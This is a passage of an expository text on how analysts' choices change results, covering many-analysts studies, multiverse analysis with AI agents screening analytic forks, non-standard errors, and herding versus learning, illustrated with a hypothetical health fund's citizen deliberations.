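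### AI agents that list and screen the forks

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, divide this work among AI agents. Their *agentic multiverse analysis* starts from a published paper's data and code. One agent reproduces the published estimate, and another lists the possible forks. A third screens the options, rating each as valid, questionable or invalid under conditions adapted from Simonsohn and colleagues, and chooses the significance test. After the screening, a fourth agent runs the specifications and a fifth checks its code. The screening agent therefore cannot reject an option because of the result it produces, although the published answer is known from the start.

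Gao and Xiao applied the system to ten papers from a leading management journal. The agents listed 1,857 options and rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. For each paper, the system crossed the valid options at the four to eight forks it selected as most important, kept the other forks at a default, and added some questionable options. This produced 1,755 specifications in all. A published conclusion "survives" in a specification if the estimate has the same direction as the published one and p < 0.05 under the chosen test.

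| Paper and claim | Specifications | Same direction | Conclusion survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% |
| B | 243 | 72% | 9% |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% |
| D, first outcome | 96 | 99% | 78% |
| D, second outcome | 96 | 40% | 7% |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% |
| F, main analysis | 96 | 100% | 67% |
| F, secondary analysis | 74 | 68% | 20% |
| G | 110 | 95% | 17% |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% |
| I | 168 | 64% | 10% |
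| J | 192 | 93% | 47% |

The highest survival figure for any claim is 78%, for the first of Paper D's two outcomes. Gao and Xiao describe survival as ranging from unanimous to zero, but only the direction was ever unanimous.

A finding can be true even if its figure is low. In Paper C, a policy applied to whole areas, but the published analysis calculated uncertainty as if smaller units had received it separately. Correcting this raised the p-value of the paper's own specification from below 0.001 to 0.15, while the typical estimate stayed at least as large as the published one. The study may have covered too few areas to support a firm conclusion. A high figure can also be misleading. Paper J's conclusion survived in 91 specifications, but 90 of these also showed an "effect" before the treatment happened.

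Paper A shows why the joint test is useful. It compares behaviour before and after a policy change, and only 30% of its distinct estimates were individually significant. The agents pretended that the policy had changed on each of 172 other dates and recomputed the curve each time. The real curve's median was more extreme than chance would usually produce (p = 0.035). But this result depended on which dates the agents chose. They had first used dates closer to the real change, which gave p = 0.09. They moved the dates because the real change fell inside most of the comparison periods. That is a good reason, but the move also made the result statistically significant. Another AI model rejected this kind of test for Paper A.

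The strongest argument for the system is its low cost. The ten assessments cost $553 in total, between $28 and $96 per paper, and typically took about three hours of agent time. At that price, authors could run one before submitting a paper.

It is harder to judge whether the screening can be trusted. In three of the ten papers, the screening agent ruled the authors' headline choice invalid. Some of these rulings follow well-established statistical advice, but others are open to dispute. For Paper H, a second AI model chose a different significance test and found 38% survival instead of zero. Gao and Xiao anonymised the papers and kept the detailed assessments confidential, which protects the authors but prevents outsiders from checking the rulings.

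Gao and Xiao acknowledge that they did not draw the ten papers as a single random sample, so the survival rates are not estimates for the journal or for published research in general. They also don't know how often the system raises false alarms. They warn that the survival rate is not a formal test, that a low rate can reflect a small sample, and that agents make mistakes. They want researchers and editors to treat the assessments as evidence that authors can challenge rather than as verdicts.

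### Listed choices and unlisted ones

A multiverse analysis can show the effect of each analytic choice more clearly than a many-analysts study can. Two teams usually differ in several choices, so it is hard to tell which choice made their results differ. In a multiverse, the analyst can change one choice while holding the rest fixed, and can also run combinations that no team picked.

A multiverse analysis can only include choices that somebody has listed. Many-analysts studies can reveal choices that the organisers would never have thought of, and AI agents don't fully replace them. In a pilot by Gao and Xiao, none of 150 AI agents used an approach that 58% of human teams had used on similar questions, though the wording of the instructions may have discouraged it. In AI assessments of published papers, when one model missed an important analytic choice that another had found, the conclusion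 looked more robust than it otherwise would have.

The two designs also weight the options differently. If 28 of 29 teams adjust for a player's position, not adjusting accounts for one of the 29 results in a many-analysts study but half the specifications in a multiverse. An unweighted multiverse therefore discards some information about what experts find reasonable, though popularity is a poor guide to truth. A sensible compromise would be to collect forks from several people and several AI models, screen them, and run the combinations.

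### Who screens the moral forks?

The fund could try the same compromise with its deliberation by listing advisers, framings and orders of argument and then sorting them into groups. Some of the screening would be easy, since two wordings of the same argument are redundant and an argument that relies on a false survival rate is factually wrong. The order in which an adviser raises two arguments looks like a Type E choice, and any effect it had would be process noise.

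Framings are harder. One briefing might present the issue as how to save the most years of life, and another as what the fund owes to people who have paid into it for decades. An organiser who cares only about years of life would remove the second framing as irrelevant, while one who sees the fund as a promise to its members might remove the first. Either could publish the exclusion in advance with detailed reasons, which would satisfy much of what Del Giudice and Gangestad ask of a statistician.

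The fund's analyst could reject adjusting for hospital returns without knowing whether younger patients live longer, because her reason came from how treatment works. The reason for rejecting a moral framing would usually be a view about which considerations matter, which is what the citizens are meeting to decide. If an AI agent or a panel of philosophers made the decision instead, it would still depend on their view of what matters. Ruling out the argument from past contributions, for example, would seem to require already having answered part of the fund's question.

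## Non-standard errors as a measure of variation between analysts

The range of the red-card teams' estimates is a crude measure of how much analysts vary. It depends entirely on the two most extreme teams, and it tends to widen as more teams take part. Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Nonstandard Errors*, use a measure that is easier to compare with the standard error. They define the *non-standard error* as the interquartile range of the teams' estimates:

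NSE = Q₀.₇₅(x) − Q₀.₂₅(x)

Here *x* is the set of estimates. A quarter of them lie below Q₀.₂₅ and three-quarters lie below Q₀.₇₅. If the middle half of the estimates runs from 2% to 5%, the non-standard error is 3 percentage points, no matter how far the other estimates lie outside that range.

The definition rests on a simple model, X_j = e_j + ε_j. Team *j*'s estimate X_j is the sum of e_j, the answer its method would give with unlimited data, and ε_j, its sampling error, whose typical size is the standard error. With very many teams and a very large dataset, the sampling errors shrink toward zero and the non-standard error approaches the interquartile range of the e_j alone. If every team chose the same method, the non-standard error would be zero.

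Variation can also come from computational error, where a slip in the code produces a number that the team's own method would not have given. Menkveld and colleagues want their measure to capture results that are "erratic as opposed to erroneous", but the organisers only see the numbers that teams report, so the measure includes slips too. Such slips may not be rare. A certification agency reran the teams' code and gave it an average reproducibility score of 64.5 out of 100. Most of the code reproduced the reported results either almost perfectly or barely at all.

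The non-standard error also does not capture any bias that all the analysts share. If every team relied on the same mislabelled records, all their estimates would shift together and the differences between them would stay the same.

### 164 teams and 720 million trades

The data came from Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, and covered trading from 2002 to 2018 in EuroStoxx 50 index futures, contracts whose value follows a basket of large euro-area companies. The 164 teams, each with one or two members, chose a measure for each of six market features, estimated its average yearly percentage change, and reported a standard error. Some features were abstract, such as market efficiency, which here means how closely prices resemble a random walk. Others were simpler, such as clients' share of trading volume, which was fairly easy to calculate because the records showed whether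 each trade was for a client.

To compare an interquartile range with a standard error, which is a standard deviation, Menkveld and colleagues multiply the teams' median standard error by 1.35, the ratio of the interquartile range to the standard deviation in a normal distribution. They report the converted figure for market efficiency, and the table uses the same conversion for the other five features. Apart from the ratios, the figures are percentages or percentage points per year. They are from before the teams received any feedback, which later cut the non-standard errors by about half.

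| Yearly change in | Median estimate | Non-standard error | 1.35 × median standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −1.1 | 6.7 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Realised spread (a trading cost), all trades | 0.0 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 1.1 |
| Clients' share of volume | −3.3 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Realised spread, clients' trades | 0.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| Share of clients' orders that execute immediately | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
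| Clients' gross trading revenue | 0.0 | 21.4 | 13.1 | 1.6 |

So the choice of analyst mattered about as much as chance variation in the sample. It mattered less for the more concrete questions, though even for clients' share of volume, the non-standard error was over a third of the median estimate. For market efficiency, the middle half of the estimates ranged from a fall of 6.2% a year to a rise of 0.5%.

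These ratios are rough, because the teams also disagreed about the standard error. For market efficiency, a quarter of the teams reported a standard error of 0.5 or less, and a quarter reported 9.3 or more. Using the lower figure would raise the ratio from 2.0 to about 10, while using the higher one would reduce it to about 0.5.

Menkveld and colleagues also tested whether sampling error alone could explain the disagreement. For each feature, they counted the estimates that differed significantly from the median, after correcting for making 164 comparisons. They found at least 11 such estimates for every feature and 38 for clients' share of volume, so they rejected the idea that all the teams' methods were estimating the same number. The test relies on the teams' own standard errors, some of which may be too small.

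### Outliers and the choice of statistic

One team reported that market efficiency had risen by 74,491% a year. Another put the change in clients' realised spread at −6,275,383%. A common choice of method can produce figures this extreme without any typing error. If a measure halves one day and doubles the next, it ends where it began, but its daily changes of −50% and +100% average +25%. If this pattern repeats over 250 trading days, the average adds up to 6,250% a year. Averaging the changes in the measure's logarithm would give zero. Menkveld and colleagues reran the main combinations of choices and found that this effect could be enormous for teams that averaged daily percentage changes.

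In the working paper *Non-Standard Errors* (2021), Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues defined the non-standard error as the standard deviation of the teams' estimates. For market efficiency, this was 5,817.5%, almost all of it due to one team. To limit the effect of outliers, they relied mainly on *winsorised* data, replacing the most extreme 2.5% of estimates at each end with the value at the cut-off. This reduced the figure to 20.6%.

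Switching to the interquartile range solves the problem of outliers but also changes some of the findings. For clients' share of volume, the ratio of non-standard to standard error falls from 1.3 in the working paper, which suggests that analysts mattered more than sampling, to 0.6 when calculated from the published quartiles, which suggests the opposite.

The interquartile range also doesn't show how far the outer half of the estimates lie from the rest. For clients' trading revenue, it was 21.4 points. If the estimates had been normally distributed, the middle 80% would have spanned about 41 points, but they spanned 248.5. Someone who commissions a single analysis could easily get one of the outer results, so it seems best to report a wider range as well.

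### What the teams expected

The organisers asked each team to predict the standard deviation of all the teams' estimates. They picked a fifth of the teams at random and paid each $300 if one of its predictions, also picked at random, was within 50% of the true figure. On average, the predictions were 71.7% too low. The shortfall ranged from 9.0% (not statistically significant) for clients' share of volume to 99.5% for market efficiency.

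The 99.5% figure overstates how badly the teams predicted the variation, because it mostly reflects one team's estimate of 74,491%. It implies an average prediction of about 29%, which is higher than the winsorised standard deviation of 20.6%. But a few very high predictions must have pulled that average up, because even after Menkveld and colleagues removed the top and bottom 2.5% of estimates, at least three-quarters of the teams had guessed too low for five of the six features. They say in hindsight that they should also have asked for predictions of the interquartile range.

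### Did better work agree more?

The abstract of the 2021 working paper says that non-standard errors varied only weakly with team quality, reproducibility and peer ratings, while the abstract of the 2024 article says that they were smaller for more reproducible or higher-rated research. Both versions used the same teams and first-round estimates, but the statistical method changed.

Following a preregistered plan, the 2021 analysis took the logarithm of each estimate's squared distance from the average and tested whether better work had smaller values. The outliers ruined this comparison. The 74,491% estimate raised the average for market efficiency to 446%, so teams that reported −1% and −24% looked almost equally wrong, both more than 440 points off. None of the quality measures was significant in the raw data. In the winsorised data, reproducibility was significant and team quality was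 weakly significant, but peer ratings were not significant.

After comments from the journal's referees, Menkveld and colleagues switched to *quantile regression*, which estimates how the quartiles change as quality rises. With this method, an increase of one standard deviation was associated with a non-standard error that was 25.0% smaller for reproducibility, 33.3% smaller for peer rating, and 2.8% larger for team quality, which is based on publications, seniority and experience. They show that the old and new estimates for reproducibility are similar in size, but they don't make this comparison for peer ratings.

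The new method is better suited to data with such extreme values, but the researchers chose it after seeing the results. The link with peer ratings appears only under this method, so that finding deserves less confidence than the one on reproducibility. Even teams that did good work disagreed. In the working paper, the nine teams that scored highly on every measure of quality produced estimates for market efficiency with a standard deviation of 10.1%.

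### Combining the two errors

A reader of a single study might want one figure for both kinds of uncertainty. The usual rule for adding independent errors is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. With a standard error of 0.10 and a non-standard error of 0.12:

√(0.10² + 0.12²) = √0.0244 ≈ 0.16

This works only if both figures are standard deviations. If the 0.12 were an interquartile range, dividing it by 1.35 would convert it to a standard deviation, assuming a normal distribution, and the total would be 0.13.

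The two errors must also be uncorrelated. Analysts who choose their method after looking at the data, as Gelman and Loken describe, may choose one that favours whatever the sample happens to exaggerate, which would correlate the errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the total would be 0.19.

Adding the full standard error to the non-standard error can count some sampling error twice, because teams that use the same data in different ways can pick up different flukes. One team in the finance study might compare price movements over seconds and minutes, while another compares days and months. Menkveld and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times and found only weak correlations between the results of different methods, averaging between 0.02 and 0.22 for the six features. If the teams' own analyses were as weakly correlated, a good part of the measured non-standard error was sampling error.

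Even when these conditions hold, the total of 0.16 applies to one analyst picked at random from the pool. Averaging the estimates of 16 analysts would cut the non-standard error to 0.12/√16 = 0.03 and the total to just over 0.10. Averaging would hardly reduce the standard error if the analysts shared the same sampling error, and it would not reduce any shared bias.

### Are volunteers a sample of anything?

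It isn't clear what population the analysts in such a study represent. Menkveld and colleagues advertised through professional channels and screened applicants for experience. Of the teams, 31% had a member with a publication in a leading finance or economics journal, and 52% included an associate or full professor. Members lived in 34 countries. Menkveld and colleagues consider them reasonably representative of academics who work on such questions. They do seem to be suitable researchers, but they weren't a random sample of such academics, and researchers who can spare two months for a group project may differ from those who can't.

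Everyone who finished the study became a co-author whatever they found, so the teams had little reason to hunt for a significant result. Published papers also go through more review than the teams' work did. For both reasons, Menkveld and colleagues think published estimates would vary less than their teams' estimates. Lower variation would not be entirely good, because researchers who all hunt for the same kind of result will agree more but also be more biased.

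A non-standard error depends on the pool of analysts as well as the question and the dataset. If the organisers had recruited all 164 teams from one department that taught one method, the non-standard error would have been much smaller, but the estimates might have been no closer to the truth.

### Splitting the health fund's spread

The health fund can start to interpret its twenty-four ratings by applying the sum-of-squares rule in reverse. Suppose the 288 citizens each give a rating before they deliberate, with a standard deviation of 20. The fund assigns people to groups at random, so some groups will start with more supporters of the young than others. If each group averaged its members' ratings, random assignment alone would give a standard error of 20/√12, or 5.8 points.

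Suppose that the groups' final ratings have a standard deviation of 10, which is a variance of 10² = 100. Random membership accounts for 400/12 ≈ 33 of that variance. Because variances add, subtracting this share leaves about 67, which is a standard deviation of √67 ≈ 8.2.

That remainder is the nearest thing the fund has to a non-standard error, since every group had the same briefing. It includes process noise, any differences in how groups understood "priority", and any adviser effect, which the fund can isolate only if it assigns advisers by design. But some of it may come from good arguments that only some groups thought of, which the fund would not want to dismiss as noise. For example, one group might have noticed that poorer people tend to die younger, so a rule based on age treats them differently.

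The split depends on the assumption that every member counts equally. If one person in each group determined half of its rating and the other eleven shared the rest, random membership alone would produce a standard deviation of 10.4, enough to account for all the variation between groups. The fund could check for this by comparing each group's final rating with its members' initial ones.

Outliers are less of a worry here than in the finance study because ratings must fall between 0 and 100. The standard deviation is therefore a reasonable measure, and it lets the fund split the variance. But twenty-four groups give only a rough estimate of it. If the ratings are roughly normal, an observed standard deviation of 10 is compatible with a true value from 7.8 to 14.0. Subtracting the same 33 units of variance for membership leaves a standard deviation between 5.2 and 12.8 points.

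## Why coded choices leave most of the variation unexplained

To find out what produced the spread that random membership can't account for, the fund could record what each group did, code it as a list of choices, and check which choices predict the ratings. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) tried this with data analysts in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, coding 166 features of the analyses and the analysts, but could not explain about 95% of the variation in results.

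### Seventy-three teams and one hypothesis

The 73 teams, with 161 researchers in total, tested the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policies. They received data from a long-running international survey covering 31 countries, including six questions about what governments should provide, such as health care and pensions. They also received figures for each country's immigrant population and its yearly change. The teams first reproduced a published study that had mostly found no effect, then designed their own analyses and submitted a plan before running them.

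One team concluded that the data couldn't test the hypothesis, and another team's models never produced an estimate. The other 71 teams produced 1,253 models, or specifications, with between 1 and 124 from each team. Most teams submitted at least 12, because they ran each of the six questions with both measures of immigration. A little over half of the estimates were not significantly different from zero. About a quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 17% were significantly positive. Sixteen teams gave a separate verdict for each measure of immigration, which made 89 verdicts in all: 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it, and 12 called it untestable with these data. (The paper gives the 23 as 28.5%, but 23 out of 89 is 25.8%.)

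Breznau and colleagues then listed 166 "decisions" from across all the models, a term they stretched to cover analysts' expertise and prior beliefs as well as modelling choices. They set aside 59 that only one or two teams had made, because the effect of a choice unique to one team can't be separated from everything else about that team. They tested the other 107 as predictors of the results in a regression, adding them in groups and keeping only those that improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. Their preferred model kept 18 variables.

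### What the percentages measure

The unexplained share of the variance is the variance of the regression's prediction errors divided by the variance of the estimates. It is 0% if the choices predict every estimate exactly, and 100% if they predict no better than guessing the overall average.

| Quantity | What varies | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Total numerical variance | All 1,253 estimates | 95.2% |
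| Between-team variance | The teams' typical estimates | 82.4% |
| Deviance in verdicts | Supported, rejected or not testable | 80.1% |

Research design accounted for 2.6% of the total variance and the researchers' characteristics for at most 1.2%. The only other explained variance, about 1% of the total, came from conditions the organisers randomly assigned for a separate small experiment.

Total variance includes differences among each team's own models as well as differences between teams. *Reply to Engzell* (Breznau and Rinke, 2023) attributes 11.2% of the variance to differences between teams, so nearly nine-tenths of the variation behind the 95.2% figure arose within teams. If the figures from the two publications are comparable, unexplained differences between teams make up only about 9% of the total variance (0.824 × 11.2%). This is the part most relevant to a reader who wonders what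 another team would have found.

Verdicts are categories, so they need a different measure. *Deviance* is −2 times the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the verdict a team reached, summed over all the verdicts. With no information about a team, the best guess for its chance of rejecting the hypothesis is 61%. A team that did reject it then adds 1.0 to the deviance. If the team's coded choices raise the predicted chance to 90%, the team adds only 0.2. The choices and characteristics that Breznau and colleagues coded reduced the deviance by about a fifth.

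A team's statistical results didn't fully determine its verdict either. In *Reply to Mathur et al* (2023), Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke report that a team's rate of significant results explained 25% of the variation in verdicts, more than any other variable. The 2022 paper gives about a third for a similar measure. Both figures are hard to reconcile with 80.1% unexplained, so they presumably come from different calculations, but all three imply that teams with similar results often drew different conclusions.

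### Choices that matter only in combination

For comparison, Breznau and colleagues simulated 2,304 models and found that 23 decisions explained just over 16% of the variance in the results. The real teams' coded decisions explained more than 11 percentage points less. Breznau and colleagues take this gap as a sign that real analysts vary in ways a simulation misses.

In the simulation, the regression also left 84% of the variance unexplained. Analysts' habits and mistakes don't affect simulated models, and the same choices always produce the same number. If the simulated models differed only in the 23 decisions, those decisions fully determined every result, and the unexplained variance would have to come from the way choices combine.

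As an extreme example, suppose two forks, A and B, each have options +1 and −1, and the result is +1 if the choices match and −1 if they don't.

| | B = +1 | B = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| **A = +1** | +1 | −1 |
| **A = −1** | −1 | +1 |

Switching A from −1 to +1 raises the result by 2 when B is +1 and lowers it by 2 when B is −1, so A's average effect is zero. The same is true of B. These average effects are called *main effects*, and a regression that includes only them explains 0% of the variance. Adding the *interaction*, which here is the product A × B, raises this to 100%. Effects in real data rarely cancel completely, but they can cancel in part. For instance, adjusting for national income might raise the estimate in a sample of rich countries and lower it in a sample that also includes poorer ones.

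Breznau and colleagues searched for such combinations at the request of the journal's reviewers. They listed 5,565 pairs of decisions, of which 2,637 were usable, and ran about a million regressions on randomly chosen sets of seven pairs. None of the interactions they found explained more than their earlier models had.

This is weak evidence against interactions, because there were too few teams to find them. Testing seven interactions takes 21 variables, since the model must also include each pair's main effects, and the study had 87 team-level cases. That is about four cases per variable. The researchers cite ten as a bare minimum and would ideally want closer to fifty. They also searched only for interactions between pairs of choices. If a result depended on the product of three choices, no pair would explain any of the variation, just as neither A nor B does alone in the table.

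### Unlisted choices and plain mistakes

A regression also can't include a choice that nobody coded. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes software that uses language models to find choices in analysts' code without starting from a fixed list. The software was applied to 223 analyses of the red-card data, 204 by AI agents and 19 by human teams. It found 317 decision points, or forks, most of which only a few analyses had reached. Only 17 forks were reached by at least a quarter of the analyses and substantially divided the analyses that reached them.

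The researchers who generated the AI analyses had already sorted the agents' choices into a fixed scheme of 21 categories, but a third of the 1,120 items fitted none of them. ForkSCOPE recovered at least 91% of the same researchers' shorter list of eleven main decision points. However, 60% of the decision points it found most often were missing from that list, including several that over half the analyses had reached. When Balaji and colleagues tried to recover the decisions from the written reports alone, without the code, they found only about 64% for the AI agents and 53% for the human teams.

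A fuller list of forks explains more of the variation but still leaves much of it unexplained. With 36 forks, Balaji and colleagues accounted for 49% of the variation in the AI agents' verdicts. On analyses it had not been fitted to, the same kind of model accounted for 29% of the variation in verdicts and 8% of the variation in the size of the estimate. The software's list also changed when it was rerun on identical input, ranging from 281 to 317 forks. These results come from a single case study that used one company's language models.

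Some of the variation may not come from choices. In *The reliability of replications* (2025), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues had 85 teams try to reproduce a published result on immigration and policy preferences, using the original data and method. The organisers gave some teams the original code and others only a description. The teams with code matched 76.9% of the results to the second decimal place, and those without it matched 48.1%. Both groups matched direction and statistical significance more often, at 95.7% and 89.3% respectively. The causes of failure included mistakes and small differences in procedure. Even after the organisers had dealt with the mistakes, only the teams with the code reliably succeeded.

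In the 2022 study, the organisers checked each team's code, and some results changed after they found mistakes or code that didn't match the team's intended model. Because of these checks, mistakes are probably not the main source of the unexplained variation, although this kind of check could miss code that runs without errors but does the wrong thing.

### One question or several?

Other critics think the teams were not all answering the same question. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, points out that immigration could affect support for unemployment benefits differently from support for pensions, and that comparing countries is different from following one country over time. He thinks it would be remarkable if tests of so many different hypotheses did not vary in their results. He adds that the published study the teams started from contains 174 estimates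 with a similarly broad range, and that most of the teams' estimates lie close to zero. On his reading, the project may have replicated a null result.

Breznau and Rinke reply that between-team variation matters even at 11.2% of the total, because a study's single conclusion usually becomes its headline. They also say that broad variation remained after they adjusted for the measures each team had used, up to eight in all. The choice of measure therefore does not fully explain the variation. But teams that use the same measure can still have different questions in mind, and a list of coded choices may not record that.

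Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, similarly argue that teams in the red-card study chose different designs because they read the research question differently. The question could mean whether dark-skinned players receive more red cards or whether referees punish them more harshly for the same foul. When Auspurg and Brüderl reanalysed the data with one precisely defined question, the results varied only within a narrow range.

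Huntington-Klein and Pörtner (2025) designed the study in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* partly to test this claim. They and their colleagues had 146 teams estimate how much Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, a US programme for immigrants who had arrived as children, changed the chance that eligible people worked full-time. Every team did the task three times, with tighter instructions each time.

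| Round | What the organisers fixed | Interquartile range of estimates | Interquartile range of sample sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question and the data source | 3.1 points | 295,187 |
| 2 | Also the affected group and the comparison group | 4.0 points | 29,144 |
| 3 | Also the cleaned data | 2.4 points | About 0 |

The estimates moved slightly further apart in the second round, when they should have come closer together if an unclear question were the main problem. Huntington-Klein and Pörtner mostly attribute this to teams that did not fully follow the instructions. The estimates were closest in the third round, though the fall in their variance was not statistically significant. Practice could also have contributed, since the same teams did the rounds in the same order.

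These results neither confirm nor refute Auspurg and Brüderl's explanation, because a clearer question can have little effect on teams that don't follow it. But they suggest that much of the variation can remain even when the question is clear. In the last round, the teams had the same rows of data and the same comparison to make, and the middle half of their estimates still covered about three-quarters of the original range.

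### How much variation was there to explain?

Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, dispute that the immigration results varied much. In 90% of the estimates, a one-unit increase in immigration changed support for social policy by less than 0.037 standard deviations in either direction, which is less than a fifth of the conventional benchmark for a "small" effect. With tens of thousands of survey respondents, even a tiny estimate can be statistically significant, so counting significant results made the teams look further apart than they were.

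Mathur and colleagues also suggest that much of the unexplained variation is ordinary statistical error. After removing it, they estimate that 90% of the true effects lie within 0.014 of zero. If both ranges are proportional to standard deviations, only about 14% of the variance (0.014²/0.037²) reflects real differences in what the models were estimating. That would leave little systematic variation for a regression on coded choices to explain.

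Their calculation may remove too much. The teams all used the same survey, so their sampling errors overlap, and treating those errors as independent would exaggerate their contribution to the differences. Some of this "error" may also come from analysts' choices, since models that use different parts of the data can pick up different flukes, as in the finance study. But such choices have no consistent effect that a regression could detect. Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke accept that they should have paid more attention to the size of the effects. Their point about verdicts still holds, because the teams reached opposite conclusions from these small estimates.

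### Did the researchers' politics matter?

The 2022 study found no significant link between researchers' attitudes and their results. Breznau and the economist George Borjas revisited the question in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026), using what the researchers had said before the analysis about whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. They report average estimates of 0.014 for pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. Adjusting for academic discipline, expertise and team size widened the gap between the pro- and anti-immigration teams from 0.033 to 0.085 (standard error 0.031).

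Borjas and Breznau argue that the earlier regression could not have detected ideology's effect through modelling choices, because it controlled for those choices. Suppose that every team that wants tougher immigration laws leaves out a certain group of countries, and that this lowers its estimate by 0.05. Among teams that made the same choice about those countries, ideology will appear to make no difference, even though it determined that choice. Borjas and Breznau find that combinations of five design choices account for about two-thirds of the gap between the estimates of pro- and anti-immigration teams.

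Borjas and Breznau's criticism of the old regression is sound, but their new evidence is shaky. The large gap appears only after adjustment for discipline. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) say that a coding error effectively excluded 80 data points, from four teams, that contradicted the hypothesis. Each team was the only one in its disciplinary category, so the regression's term for that category fitted the team's results perfectly and they contributed nothing to the estimate for ideology. When Auspurg and Brüderl corrected the error, the effect was no longer significant. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, they ran 84 specifications and found a significant effect in three, all of them Borjas and Breznau's own or close variants.

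Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, reject these criticisms and say they had already acknowledged the limits of a small sample. PsyPost's *158 scientists used the same data but their politics predicted the results* reports that they had run 883 models of their own as a check. The two sides disagree about which specifications belong in the multiverse because they disagree about how to classify four teams. For now it seems best to treat the influence of ideology as unproven. The original null result is not good evidence against it, because that regression was unsuited to detecting it.

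### Coding the fund's transcripts

The fund could have coders read its twenty-four transcripts and mark which of ten arguments each group used. It would then have even fewer cases per variable than Breznau and colleagues had in their search for interactions. Ten codes unrelated to the ratings would still explain about 43% of the variance in the ratings on average (10/23), by chance. A high share of explained variance would therefore mean little unless the codes also predicted the ratings of new groups.

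A low figure would be just as hard to interpret. A group that hears the earlier case of patients aged 65 and 70 near the start of its discussion may give up the principle of saving the most years of life and end with a low rating. Another group may hear it after concluding that age should stop mattering beyond a reasonable lifespan, decide that its principle already handles the case, and feel confident enough to give a high rating. The coders would mark both groups as having discussed the case. Across many groups the two effects could cancel out, and the case would seem irrelevant even though it had affected the rating of every group that heard it.

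Coders would also miss anything left unsaid, such as an objection a member kept to herself. If the fund wanted to measure the adviser effect, it should not adjust for the arguments each group used, because advisers presumably influence groups largely through the arguments they raise. The adjustment would hide much of the effect, as adjusting for design choices may have hidden the effect of ideology.

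If the ten codes explained only a tenth of the spread that membership leaves over, the other nine-tenths would not necessarily be process noise, and the groups need not have reached their ratings more or less at random. The simulated immigration models contained no randomness, yet a regression on their choices still left 84% of the variance unexplained. Each group may have followed its reasons carefully, in an order and combination that the codes don't capture, or it may have followed whoever spoke first. The unexplained share would be the same in either case.

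## Convergence after seeing others' results: learning or herding

The health fund could try to narrow the spread of ratings by letting its twenty-four groups read one another's conclusions and deliberate again. The ratings might well converge, but the fund would need to know why before treating that as reassuring.

*Learning* here means changing a conclusion because of a reason that bears on the question. A group learns if it reads another group's transcript, realises that it misread the survival figures, and corrects its rating. *Herding* means moving towards others' conclusions simply because others hold them. A group herds if it sees that most groups gave about 60 and lowers its own rating from 80 to avoid standing out. Both groups could end with the same rating and defend it in the same words, but only the learning group would still have moved if it had read the arguments without knowing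 how many people accepted them.

### Less spread, same average

Suppose the ratings average 60, with a standard deviation of 10, and every group moves halfway to the average:

new rating = 60 + (old rating − 60)/2

A group at 80 moves to 70, and a group at 50 moves to 55. The standard deviation falls from 10 to 5, but the average stays at 60. If the right answer were 40, the average would be 20 points too high both before and after. If the fund treated the new ratings as independent, its standard error would fall from 10/√24, or about 2.0, to 5/√24, or about 1.0, even though it had learned nothing.

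Moving to the average is reasonable for a single group, because it cancels some of that group's error. The groups' typical (root-mean-square) distance from 40 would fall from 22.4 to 20.6 points. But the fund gains nothing, because it already had the average.

The spread could fall by the same amount for other reasons. If every group moved halfway towards one admired group that gave 80, the standard deviation would again be 5, but the average would rise to 70. If several groups had misread the survival figures and then corrected themselves, the standard deviation might also fall to 5, and this time the average might well be more accurate. The fund can't distinguish these cases using only the spread.

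Contact between groups would also invalidate the fund's earlier calculation. Random membership alone should produce a variance of about 33 if every member counts equally, but the new ratings have a total variance of 25. Subtracting the first from the second gives a negative number. The fund should therefore record every group's rating before any contact and use those ratings to study the spread.

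### How sensible people can follow a mistake

In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how people can herd without being timid or vain. In an *information cascade*, rational people ignore their own evidence and follow those who chose before them.

Suppose people choose in turn between two restaurants, A and B, and B is better. Each person has a private tip that is right 70% of the time. They can see earlier choices but not earlier tips, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own tip.

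1. The first person's tip favours A, so she chooses A.
2. The second person's tip also favours A, so he chooses A.
3. The third person's tip favours B. She infers that the first two had tips for A, which makes two tips against one and gives A a 70% chance of being better. She chooses A.
4. The fourth person's tip favours B. He knows that the third would have chosen A whatever her tip, so her choice tells him nothing. He faces the same two tips against one, and chooses A.

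Everyone after them does the same, even if every later tip favours B. A hundred people may agree on the strength of two tips.

The first two tips are both wrong 9% of the time and both right 49% of the time. Otherwise they cancel out, and the next two people start afresh. The crowd therefore settles on the worse restaurant in 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%, of cases. If 25 people each voted according to their own tip, the majority would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

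Sharing the tips would have prevented the mistake in this example. If the third person had announced her tip along with her choice, the fourth would have counted two tips on each side and followed his own. This is a reason for the fund to circulate transcripts rather than ratings.

The diners assume that one restaurant really is better, but the fund's question about how much priority to give younger patients may have no correct answer. If it doesn't, another group's rating can't be evidence of one. The rating might still indicate what a group would think after hearing more arguments, but it would be better for the group to hear those arguments.

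### The finance teams' four stages

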